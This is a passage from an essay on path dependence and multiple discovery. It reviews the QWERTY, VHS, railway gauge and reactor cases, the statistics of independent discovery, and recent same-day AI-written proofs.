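The parties did not differ significantly on any statement in the two worlds without this information, but they often did in the other eight. Among people with a strong party identity, the gap between the parties in the share who agreed averaged 29 percentage points, compared with about 10 in the worlds without influence. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree in at least one world and less likely in at least one other. For example, Democrats backed a statement about students' character and Republicans opposed it in one world, while the parties took the reverse positions in four others. Between pairs of worlds, the party more likely to agree changed 49 percent of the time, about as often as it would by chance.

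The first ten people to respond in each world strongly affected this. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the worlds without influence correlated with that later gap at only 0.18 (0.43 elsewhere in the article). The first ten answers therefore predicted the result better than the parties' independent opinions did.

In the second experiment, participants also explained each party's likely position and competed for 100 dollars by predicting it. The researchers expected this to strengthen the influence of earlier participants, but 38 percent of the predictions went against what those participants had done. The results now correlated more strongly with the worlds without influence (0.69) than with the first ten people's responses (0.42), reversing the pattern of the first experiment. For the same 20 statements, the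 outcome depended less on early participants when people stopped to think about what each party would want than when they mostly followed their party.

The song markets showed signs of converging, but Macy and colleagues found no such sign in their worlds, and they had designed the experiment with that in mind. Participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a few dissenters could narrow a lead without changing what the next person saw, and the lead did not wear away gradually. Macy and colleagues argue that people in real life also find it easier to tell which party supports an issue than how strongly. But they had chosen statements on which the parties barely differed, and in Arthur's model, too, luck has the most influence when the differences are small. They accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on subjects such as reproductive rights, where ten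 early answers would be unlikely to reverse the parties' positions.

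## Were QWERTY, VHS and other standards accidents?

Salganik and colleagues could compare which songs won in eight separate markets, but nobody can rerun the typewriter market that way, so the evidence about a real technology comes from old letters, sales figures and typing tests. Arguments over that evidence often mix up three questions: whether early accidents decided which option won, whether the winner was worse than a rival, and whether anyone at the time could have known it was worse and corrected the choice. The answers can differ. In Arthur's model, a worse product can win in every rerun, and luck can decide between two equally good ones.

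The economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life. In the second, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people take or stay on a worse path even though someone could have recognised a better one and there was a workable way to reach it.

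Only the third degree conflicts with the standard economic view of markets, and Liebowitz and Margolis expected it to be rare, because anyone who sees that a better technology is losing can profit by buying the rights to it, selling it below cost to the first users and charging more later. They also count the cost of switching, so keeping an existing standard is not a mistake if changing it would cost more than it gained.

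Their first degree covers any durable decision, including a factory's carefully planned choice of how to power its machines. The classification therefore does not distinguish accidents from deliberate choices, and deciding whether a standard won by luck requires separate evidence.

### David's keyboard story

The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter the standard example of lock-in with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). His account begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Metal bars with letters on their ends swung up and struck the underside of the paper. Bars struck in quick succession could jam, and the typist, who could not see the printing, might not discover until much later that the machine had been repeating one letter. Sholes spent six years improving the machine and rearranged its alphabetical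 keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacture, and its mechanics finished the layout.

The QWERTY typewriter sold badly at first, and only about 5,000 existed in the United States when the 1880s began. Some rival machines had no swinging bars, so their makers could put the letters anywhere. One rival layout, the "Ideal", had DHIATENSOR in its main row, ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

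David attributed this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that most offices had. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn a skill, so manufacturers adopted the layout that typists knew. David compared the process to a Pólya urn, in which a few early draws can settle the result, and concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

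David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard came from a rival keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. David reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found Dvorak's layout so much faster that retraining a group of typists paid for itself within ten days.

### The Navy study and the 1956 test

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their article for general readers, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes how they found a copy of the Navy report on the Dvorak keyboard at Dvorak International, after several major libraries had failed to produce one. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent. The report named no authors, but Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor who later tested the keyboard for the government, wrote that Dvorak himself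 had run the experiment in 1944, when he was a lieutenant commander in the Navy.

The experiment retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent from 29 words a minute. The two gains are not comparable because the report measured them differently. For the Dvorak group, it used each typist's first and last tests. For the QWERTY group, it used the averages of the first four and last four tests, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests had by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

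Strong ran his own test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, and published it in 1956. Ten government typists practised on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong advised the government not to switch. His result is stronger evidence about retraining experienced typists than about which layout a beginner should learn, and the test included only twenty people.

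Later measurements mostly show that Dvorak is slightly faster than QWERTY. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited* (West 1998), eight experienced QWERTY typists typed common letter pairs 4 percent faster on Dvorak than on QWERTY. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the advantage between 2 and 6 percent, and the design researcher Donald Norman has estimated about 10 percent.

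By a rough calculation, a 4 percent gain offers an employer little. Suppose a typist spends 100 hours regaining her old speed and then types 4 percent faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes about 96, so she makes up the training time only after doing work that would once have taken about 2,600 hours. At four hours a day that is 650 working days, compared with the ten that David reported. A beginner has no old habits to lose, but gains little from learning Dvorak unless employers have the machines.

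QWERTY may therefore be slightly worse than the best alternative today, but there is no sign that employers have passed up a large gain. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none.

### What the critics left unanswered

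Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed a popular account of how QWERTY won. In July 1888 Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer, won a typing contest in Cincinnati on a Remington, and some histories treat this as decisive. But contests were common, so one lucky win can hardly explain QWERTY's success. A few months later Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard, and other typists came within two words a minute of McGurrin at least once.

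But David's own explanation relied on typing lessons and gave the contest only a minor role. Puffert, an economic historian whose encyclopedia article surveys the dispute, points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the lessons. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists for their own keyboards, but offered no evidence that any did so when touch typing was new. It is still unclear whether an early lead in trained typists decided the winner.

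David replied several times. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), he argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail, and that the three degrees of path dependence are of limited use to historians and mislead people about policy. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he argued that the burden of proof lay with those who believed the market had found the best option, because economic theory gives no reason to expect this when each user's choice affects the product's value to others. He also objected to judging QWERTY only by today's keyboards, because any cost would have built up over the whole period of its use, including the decades of manual typewriters.

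He counted a decisive event as a historical accident if the people involved were not weighing the consequences that matter to later analysts, even if the event was deliberate or predictable. A teacher who taught on a Remington because one was in the room would count.

David was right that QWERTY could owe its success to accidents without being a bad keyboard. But his 1985 article repeated the ten-day claim and called QWERTY the wrong system, so his critics had good reason to test those claims. His claim about the history held up better under their tests than his claim about efficiency. He wrote in the same article that one story could not show how much of the world works this way, and he later described QWERTY as a teaching example, more stable than most technologies.

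### Would a rerun always give QWERTY?

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, asked why QWERTY's letters are where they are. In Sholes's machine, 44 type bars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. With 26 letters and only 18 other characters to put between them, some letters had to be neighbours. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) worked out which ones, and counted how often these risky pairs occur in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) repeated the test with an 1896 Remington and Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. The table gives the number of risky pairs each layout would have produced on the same machine. The figure for Dvorak with Twain's text comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay,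 2025).

| Layout | Twain, 1873 machine | Dickens, 1896 machine |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

Kay argues that Sholes put two letters' typebars side by side, where they could jam, only if the letters rarely meet in English. A QWERTY typist copying Twain would have typed such a pair about once in a thousand words, and half of those cases came from proper names or from "neighbor", "enjoy" and words built on them. In the usual story, Sholes instead used a list of common pairs to separate them. Such a list would have been little help, since a random arrangement had a better than even chance of separating the twelve most common pairs, and the alphabetical keyboard already separated them.

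In 2011 Kay took this as strong support for David, because QWERTY had solved a serious but temporary problem and then outlived it. By 2013 he had changed his mind, and in *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins* he attributed the layout's success to technical merit. Arthur, Margolis and another scholar, Vergne, published responses. Arthur described the keyboard dispute as a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. Margolis suggested trying the test on French and German, and Kay did so, adding Italian. He concluded that small changes to each country's keyboard, such as those in the French AZERTY, had adapted it well to the local language.

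Whether QWERTY "always wins" depends on where the rerun begins. In 1873, when Remington was about to sell a machine whose bars jammed, a layout of this kind was likely to succeed. In the early 1860s its success was much less certain, because the machine itself might have been different. Thomas Edison patented a print wheel, which had no bars to jam, in 1872, and Lucien Crandall's typewriter of 1879 carried its letters on a revolving sleeve. The answer also depends on how precisely the outcome is described. Galbraith and Kay accept that other layouts, such as one with V and J exchanged, would have avoided jams about equally well, so a rerun could have produced a similar keyboard that was not exactly QWERTY.

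The letter counts also don't explain why buyers chose QWERTY. Osborne's speed on the Caligraph suggests that a rival could avoid crippling jams with another layout. From about 1900, machines that let typists see their work replaced Sholes's hidden ring of typebars, so the layout's original advantage mattered much less. After that, the habits of trained typists explain QWERTY's survival better than the reason for its design does.

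Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 letters and other documents of Sholes and his financier, James Densmore. The letters show that both men cared about typing speed, which counts against the legend that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. Galbraith and Kay also argue that Sholes and Densmore kept the principle behind the layout as a trade secret. Patenting it would have revealed it, so their 1878 patent showed the keyboard in a drawing without claiming or explaining it.

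The evidence for the secret is largely that the letters hardly mention keyboard design, but the inventors may simply have thought the subject unimportant. In November 1872, Densmore typed a letter on a changed keyboard and wrote that "it makes but little or no difference". In 1877, the inventors were still discussing changes that would have altered the layout. Galbraith and Kay show that QWERTY was a good design for its machine, but their case that Sholes and Densmore planned its success is much weaker.

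### Video recorders

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975, and its Japanese rival JVC followed with VHS. In 1990 Arthur used their contest as an example of increasing returns. In his account the two began at about the same time with roughly equal shares, and luck and company tactics gave VHS a small lead. The lead grew because rental shops stocked more VHS films, which led more people to buy VHS recorders. If Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the worse system won.

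The details do not fit this account well. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, so it should have won if an early lead decided the outcome. The two machines were technically very similar. *Consumer Reports* rated the VHS picture better twice, rated Betamax better once and found no difference once. The main difference was the size of the cassette. Sony made its cassette the size of a paperback so that people could carry it, which limited the first machines to an hour. JVC chose a larger cassette that held two hours.

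When Sony raised Betamax's recording time to two hours, the VHS group went to four, enough for an American football game. RCA began selling VHS recorders in the United States in the summer of 1977 for 1,000 dollars. Zenith, which sold Betamax recorders, cut its price to 996 dollars, but VHS was ahead within months. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in America, and by 1984 every maker except Sony had adopted it. The two sides matched each other's price cuts, so price explains little of the result.

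Licensing is harder to rule out. Puffert describes a 1992 study by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that film rental helped drive out Betamax but became important only after VHS was well ahead. They trace the early lead to JVC's willingness to share its system with several large competitors, the VHS group's rapid expansion of manufacturing, and VHS's longer playing time. Makers and distributors then backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that Sony recruited partners too, and that VHS won quickly in the United States, Europe and Japan.

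VHS won in all three markets, which is some evidence against luck, although the same companies sold the same machines in each. The order in which customers bought their recorders probably mattered little. Sony's choice of cassette size may have mattered a great deal, and Betamax could have won if Sony had chosen a larger cassette. The winning brand was contingent in that sense, but the success of some system with long playing times was much less so. Buyers do not seem to have lost much from VHS winning.

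### Railways and reactors

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a stronger case for accident. More than half of the world's railways now use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson knew that gauge from a small group of coal tramways near Newcastle, and he used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for many others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert concludes that if they had won, or if Stephenson had worked at almost any other mine, the later history of railway gauges would have been different.

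Many engineers today think a somewhat wider railway gauge than the standard one would be better, though not by enough to justify rebuilding. But the best gauge changed over time. Engineers in the late 1830s wanted broad track for more powerful locomotives, and from the 1860s some wanted narrow track for sharp curves in mountains. Having several gauges at once cost more than having a standard that was somewhat too narrow. North America had six in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. Early builders laid lines for local traffic and did not foresee that the lines would meet. Where traffic between regions grew quickly, as in North America, railway companies cooperated and soon settled on a common standard. Spain kept its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars.

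A better candidate for an avoidable mistake is Britain's small coal wagon, which stayed in use until the middle of the twentieth century. According to the historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert reports, larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. No railway could capture much of that saving alone, because collieries owned many of the wagons and the law required railways to carry them or pay compensation. The small wagons were replaced after the government nationalised the railways and coal mines following the Second World War. The historian Van Vleck had defended them as a cheap way of making small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited. The case comes close to the third degree of path dependence, and would qualify unless changing the ownership rules earlier would have cost more than it saved, which nobody has calculated.

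Most of the world's nuclear reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the fuel. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design won because the United States had already developed it for submarines and, during the Cold War, wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear energy quickly. Engineers then learned more about light water from each reactor they built, which made it the sensible choice for the next. Cowan thought other designs might have done better if they had been developed as much.

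The political decision behind light-water reactors is well documented, but judging their quality means comparing them with designs that nobody built in large numbers. Other countries offer a partial rerun. Britain and France both began with gas-cooled reactors and later turned to light water, while Canada kept its own heavy-water design. Light water may have been better all along, or America's head start may have made it better by the time Britain and France switched. Performance today cannot settle the question, because some of it came from that head start.

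### Petrol, steam and electric cars

In 1900 American factories made more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol ones. Petrol cars then improved quickly, gained a network of filling stations and took nearly the whole market. Arthur suggested that electric cars might have been the wiser choice, because a century of work on them would have produced far better batteries. Liebowitz and Margolis call this "hypothetical path dependence" and say that no one can prove or disprove it, since it depends on what engineers would have learned from work they never did.

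Electric cars have since returned, and in 2024 they made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide, counting plug-in hybrids. Much of the early progress in their lithium-ion batteries came from consumer electronics. Sony, which had lost the video contest, sold the first ones in 1991, and makers of cameras, phones and laptops paid for years of improvement before carmakers bought them in quantity. Government subsidies and limits on exhaust emissions also helped electric cars return.

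The petrol engine's lock-in therefore lasted most of a century, and the means of escaping it came largely from outside the car market. This fits the simulations by Marengo and Zeppini in which successful newcomers keep displacing the leaders. The lock-in does not show that buyers chose wrongly in 1900. The heavy batteries of the time gave electric cars a short range, and better ones needed chemistry that did not yet exist. If electric cars had won early, that chemistry might have arrived decades sooner or only slightly sooner.

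The return of the electric car also shows why some standards are easier to leave than others. Drivers can switch one at a time, keep the same licence, habits and roads, and often charge from an electricity supply that other uses have already paid for. A railway has to change its track and trains together, and a typist has to give up a skill for a gain of a few percent. Lock-in lasts longest where people have to switch together or where the alternative is only slightly better.

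### The cases together

The table gives the most likely answer for each case on present evidence.

| Case | Did early accidents decide the winner? | Was the winner worse? | Could people have known and fixed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Partly. It suited the first machine, and an early lead in trained typists probably helped | Not on that machine, but perhaps a few percent slower today | No. Retraining cost more than it was likely to gain |
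| VHS | Mostly no, though Sony's choice of cassette mattered | Probably not | There was little to fix |
| Railway gauge | Yes | Slightly narrow, and the mixture of gauges was costly | Rarely in advance, but some regions fixed it later |
| British coal wagons | No single accident. Old ownership rules outlived their purpose | Yes | Probably, by changing the rules |
| Light-water reactors | Largely, through naval and Cold War priorities | Unknown | Unclear |
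| Petrol cars | Doubtful | Unknown, but probably not in 1900 | No. Good batteries did not exist |

These cases are famous because someone thought the market had made a mistake, and few people write about a standard that was plainly the best and won. The share of accidents in the table therefore can't be used to estimate the share among all standards. Lists of convergent evolution have a similar bias, because they leave out the lineages that did not converge.

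Accidents can seem much more common than they are if historians write about them more often than about other cases. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 standards are inferior products that won by accident. If historians write about half of those and about 1 percent of the other 950, they will cover 25 accidents and nine or ten other cases. Accidents would then make up nearly three-quarters of the published cases, although they are only 5 percent of all standards.

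Critics of lock-in choose their examples too. Liebowitz and Margolis list products that displaced established leaders, such as personal computers replacing mainframes, but their list can't include better products that never reached the market. Those products left no sales records and no users to test, so the most complete cases of lock-in may be the hardest to find. A fairer estimate of how common lock-in is would apply the three questions to every standard that an industry adopted in a given period, whether or not it later looked like a mistake.

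## Independent discovery as evidence of inevitability

Independent discoveries are evidence about whether an idea or invention would have existed without the person who created it. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each worked out natural selection without knowing of the other's theory, so biology would almost certainly have had it even if Darwin had died young. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples, and call a discovery that only one person or team makes a singleton. Some argue that if multiples are common, individual discoverers are replaceable and a rerun of history would produce much the same science and technology.

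In 1922, the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently, including the steamboat, to which five men had a claim. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) gave the reasoning behind such lists in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, arguing that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers turn to the problem.

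Merton had already gone further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a singleton, or discovery made only once, is usually one that others were still working towards when someone made it first. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes one of Merton's better arguments for this, that scientists worry so much about being first. The chemist Henry Cavendish also left many discoveries unpublished, and others later made them again. Merton still thought genius mattered, because it would take several lesser scientists to make the discoveries that one great scientist makes alone.

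Merton's hypothesis is hard to refute, because he can count any discovery made only once as a multiple that was cut short. It also leaves out the discoveries that nobody made.

### How many discoveries are missed

The psychologist Dean Simonton used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur, to estimate how many discoveries are missed. Suppose 100 researchers work on a problem and each has a 1 percent chance of solving it. On average one succeeds, but in some cases nobody does and in others several do. If the average number of discoverers is m, the probability of exactly k discoverers is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!. The table gives the results for several values of m.

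| Average number of discoverers | Nobody finds it | One finds it | Two or more find it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If possible discoveries had an average of one independent discoverer each, there would be many multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person), but more than a third of possible discoveries would go unmade. If we removed one discoverer from every discovery that was made, only 42 percent of them would still happen in the same period. For multiples to be the normal case, as Merton claimed, the average would have to be closer to three.

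The lists give a clue to the average, m, because under this model the ratio of triple to double discoveries is m/3. Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, reports that a Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that more than a third of possible discoveries are never made, which implies an average below about 1.1. When he tested three explanations on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance did best, the spirit of the times came second, and individual genius came last.

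Brannigan and Wanner argued that a different distribution fitted better, one in which news of a discovery discourages others from making it again. Simonton replied that this effect was too small to change the predictions, and that it ran in the opposite direction in three data sets.

A model can fit the observed multiples well without determining how many discoveries are missed. In 1986 Simonton simulated six versions of the process, which produced the same pattern of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries attract one successful discoverer on average and the other half are so obscure that nobody looks for them. The ratio of triples to doubles would be the same as if all of them attracted one on average, but 68 percent of possible discoveries would go unmade. If researchers instead kept working on each problem until someone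 solved it, missed discoveries would only be delayed.

Merton was more cautious about inevitability than his slogan suggests. He pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers a problem needs. He worried about funders who try to avoid "wasteful duplication". In the example above, funding ten researchers instead of a hundred lowers the chance that anyone succeeds from 63 to about 10 percent.

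### The same discovery, made independently

The number of multiples also depends on how finely we describe a discovery. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. The invention is therefore a multiple if we describe it as "an electric light bulb", but not if we describe it as Edison's bulb with a carbonised bamboo filament.

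Independent discoveries of the same idea can differ in ways that matter a great deal. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Secrecy kept most of them apart, which makes this one of the better natural replays of history. But the historian Spencer Weart found that the teams wrote the formula differently, and that only two of them, including the one that went on to build the bomb, made it part of their experimental work.

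Discoverers may also have drawn on the same source. Darwin and Wallace both took a central idea from Thomas Malthus's book on population, and the six nuclear teams all began with the same pre-war physics. Their agreement shows that the result did not depend on any one of them, but it does not show that the result would have come about without the shared source. Biologists face the same problem with the eyes of squid and fish, which evolved separately but from parts inherited from a common ancestor.

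Other biases work in opposite directions. Researchers who learn that someone has beaten them often drop the work, so many duplicates leave no record. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard described abandoning questions when he saw other authors following the same line. But historians look hardest for rival claimants to famous discoveries, which probably attracted the most competitors.

The telephone shows that a single case can be hard to judge. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for one at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, and the dispute that followed included accusations of plagiarism and bribery. The shared date is weak evidence, since it reflects when lawyers delivered documents. Stronger evidence is that, according to Kelly, at least three other people had built working models years earlier. Telephones would very probably have appeared without Bell, but it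 is less clear when they would have come into wide use, because Gray's own lawyer thought the device didn't deserve serious attention and advised him to drop his claim.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley has argued that near-simultaneous invention accounts for a large share of American disputes over who invented something first, and a study by the economist Adam Jaffe supports this. In 45 percent of such disputes, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 percent within a year. But these disputes arise only when two parties claim the same invention, so we cannot infer from them how common simultaneous invention is.

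Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first inventor, and the patent office held a special proceeding when two applications covered the same invention. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, compares the 1,329 cases decided between 1998 and 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of roughly one in 5,000. The true rate of duplication is probably higher, because an inventor who finds that someone already holds the patent may never apply.

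### Ordinary discoveries and important ones

Researchers have also measured how often scientists duplicate each other's work across whole fields. Biologists who work out a protein's structure normally submit it to a shared database before they publish, and the database usually keeps it confidential until then. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on closely related proteins without waiting for either paper. According to Clancy, they found this for 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. In a 1966 survey of American scientists, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5 percent of projects would eventually be beaten, which is a similar rate.

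In the Poisson model, 2.9 percent corresponds to an average of 0.06 discoverers, far below Simonton's figure for the famous lists. The two figures do not directly conflict, because the protein data cover a short period before publication ends the race, while the lists can include discoveries made years apart and favour important work.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the idea each year, the probability that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. This assumes a constant yearly chance, which may be wrong. Important ideas also attract more people. The group of related proteins that drew the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the typical group, and proteins that two teams solved went on to receive more citations than the others. If an important idea has a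 10 percent chance each year, the probability that it is still missing after 20 years falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is fairly robust but the branches and twigs are not. Discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most fragile, because few people are looking for them.

Wars offer a test of whether discoveries are inevitable because they cut scientists off from one another. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to work from the other side fell by 85 percent. The titles of the two sides' papers became less similar every year until the war ended. The work of Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. After it ended, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.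 Clancy proposes taking the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many have an American counterpart, which would measure how many major discoveries both sides made.

### Two proofs in one day

A recent multiple discovery involved AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials. Anthropic released its proof on 23 November 2026, American time, and OpenAI released its own 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Both companies also supplied versions that a computer can check.

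The gap between the announcements may not match the gap between the discoveries, because a company that sees a rival's proof has good reason to release its own at once. The proofs themselves are better evidence. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that they share some ideas but differ at several key steps, so one is unlikely to be a copy of the other. Together they are good evidence that a proof was within reach of the best AI systems of late 2026. They are much weaker evidence that mathematicians with a different literature would have found one, because both systems had presumably learned from much the same mathematical literature.

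An earlier case was less independent because one AI model supplied the ideas for both discoveries. In July 2026 two groups submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day, and both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas, according to Scientific American. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* (2026) reports that the groups learned of the coincidence when a doctoral student received one proof while he was in a meeting about the other.

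Researchers can also run a second model on a problem that the first has solved. After an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometric claim about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, Anthropic's Mythos model also solved it. In *AI #170*, thezvi notes that Mythos sometimes found the same argument and sometimes a different one. The answer was therefore more repeatable than the argument for it, much as Lenski's bacteria converged more in fitness than in their mutations.

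### The Old World and the Americas

Societies that lost contact for thousands of years provide a longer test. People reached the Americas from Asia during the last ice age, and Kelly estimates that almost no technology crossed between the two regions from about 10,000 BC until the age of sailing ships. The table gives approximate dates for some major innovations.

| Innovation | Europe, Asia and Africa | Americas |
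|---|---|---|
| Farming | From about 9000 BC in the Near East | From about 8000 BC |
| Writing | About 3200 BC in Mesopotamia | First millennium BC in Mexico and its neighbours |
| Bronze | About 3000 BC | By about AD 1000 in the Andes |
| Iron smelting | Widespread after about 1200 BC | Not before Europeans arrived |
| Wheel | By about 3000 BC | On toys and small figures only |

Farming, writing and bronze all appeared in both the Old World and the Americas, which is strong evidence that they did not depend on one society. But bronze appeared some 4,000 years later in the Andes than in the Near East, and the Inca ran a large empire without writing in the usual sense, keeping records on knotted cords. An innovation can be nearly certain to appear within ten thousand years and still be absent when a society needs it, as iron smelting was in the Americas when the Spanish landed.

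The dates for farming are closer together, but that may be partly because the end of the ice age changed the climate everywhere at once. The people who made wheeled toys clearly understood the principle of the wheel. The usual explanation for their lack of carts is that they had no oxen or horses to pull them. Llamas, the largest domestic animals in the Andes, are too small for heavy loads.

Some convergences are surprisingly detailed. Hunters in the Amazon and Borneo both used blowguns with padded, poisoned darts and held the tube with their hands close to the mouth. The order of inventions also seems to repeat. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia). Twenty-two of them also arose separately in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region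 and found a correlation of 0.93 among the first three regions and 0.85 among all four.

These parallels are weaker evidence of inevitability than they seem. Some innovations have to come in a particular order, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. Troeng's list includes only innovations that arose in all three of the first regions, so it leaves out those that did not repeat. The first Americans may also have brought some of the other 31 innovations with them. The societies were also less independent than squid and fish are, because their members belonged to one species, with the same hands and much the same needs.

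### Would another science reach the same results?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about scientific knowledge. Ian Hacking named the two sides in 1999. Inevitabilists hold that any successful investigation of a subject would arrive at roughly the results we have, while contingentists hold that an equally successful science could have reached different ones. Martin (2013) sets out the main positions in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*

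Hacking cites the physicist Sheldon Glashow as an inevitabilist because Glashow expected intelligent aliens to discover physical laws equivalent to ours. He cites Andrew Pickering as a contingentist because Pickering argued that twentieth-century physics could have been just as successful without quarks, the particles that make up protons. Pickering thought physicists constantly adjust their theories, their instruments and their understanding of those instruments until all three fit together. If they had kept their older detectors instead of building large accelerators, a different combination might have fitted equally well.

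Hacking took a middle position, in which the questions scientists ask are contingent but the answers, once settled, are close to inevitable. He also warned inevitabilists that their claim becomes trivial if they count an alien science as successful only when it shares our questions, instruments and assumptions, because such a science would of course reach our results.

Independent discoveries support the part of Hacking's view that concerns answers. Simonton's *Creativity in Science* describes an informal test. Over lunch, the psychologist Herbert Simon asked eight colleagues who were good at applied mathematics for a smooth function that would fit some data, without telling them that the data matched the radiation of a hot object. Five reached Max Planck's Nobel-winning formula within minutes. The test shows little about whether physicists would have collected those data, or recognised their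 importance, without the physics of Planck's time.

During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked on different subjects, but their results were compatible, and Americans could use Soviet theorems as soon as they saw them. Léna Soler, a philosopher of science, sets a higher standard for contingentism, under which two isolated communities would have to begin alike and end with equally successful physics that nobody could reconcile. No historical case clearly meets it. The nearest may be quantum mechanics, where James Cushing argued that physicists could have preferred David Bohm's interpretation to Niels Bohr's. The two interpretations, however, differ over what the equations mean but predict the same experimental results.

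Martin thinks the two sides disagree about kinds of contingency, not amounts. Inevitabilists accept causal dependence on some events. If the Bragg family had not gone into physics, for example, the story of how scientists found the structure of DNA would probably have been quite different. But inevitabilists deny that science could have reached different results from the same start, which is Beatty's other sense of contingency, unpredictability.

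### How many useful technologies are there?

The need to find a true answer may constrain scientists more than inventors, since many different machines can do the same job. Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* starts the case for contingency with the number of possible technologies. New technologies often combine old ones, and a hundred components allow 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Inventors explore only a small, haphazard part of these combinations, and a technology that gets an early lead tends to keep it, as Arthur's model describes.

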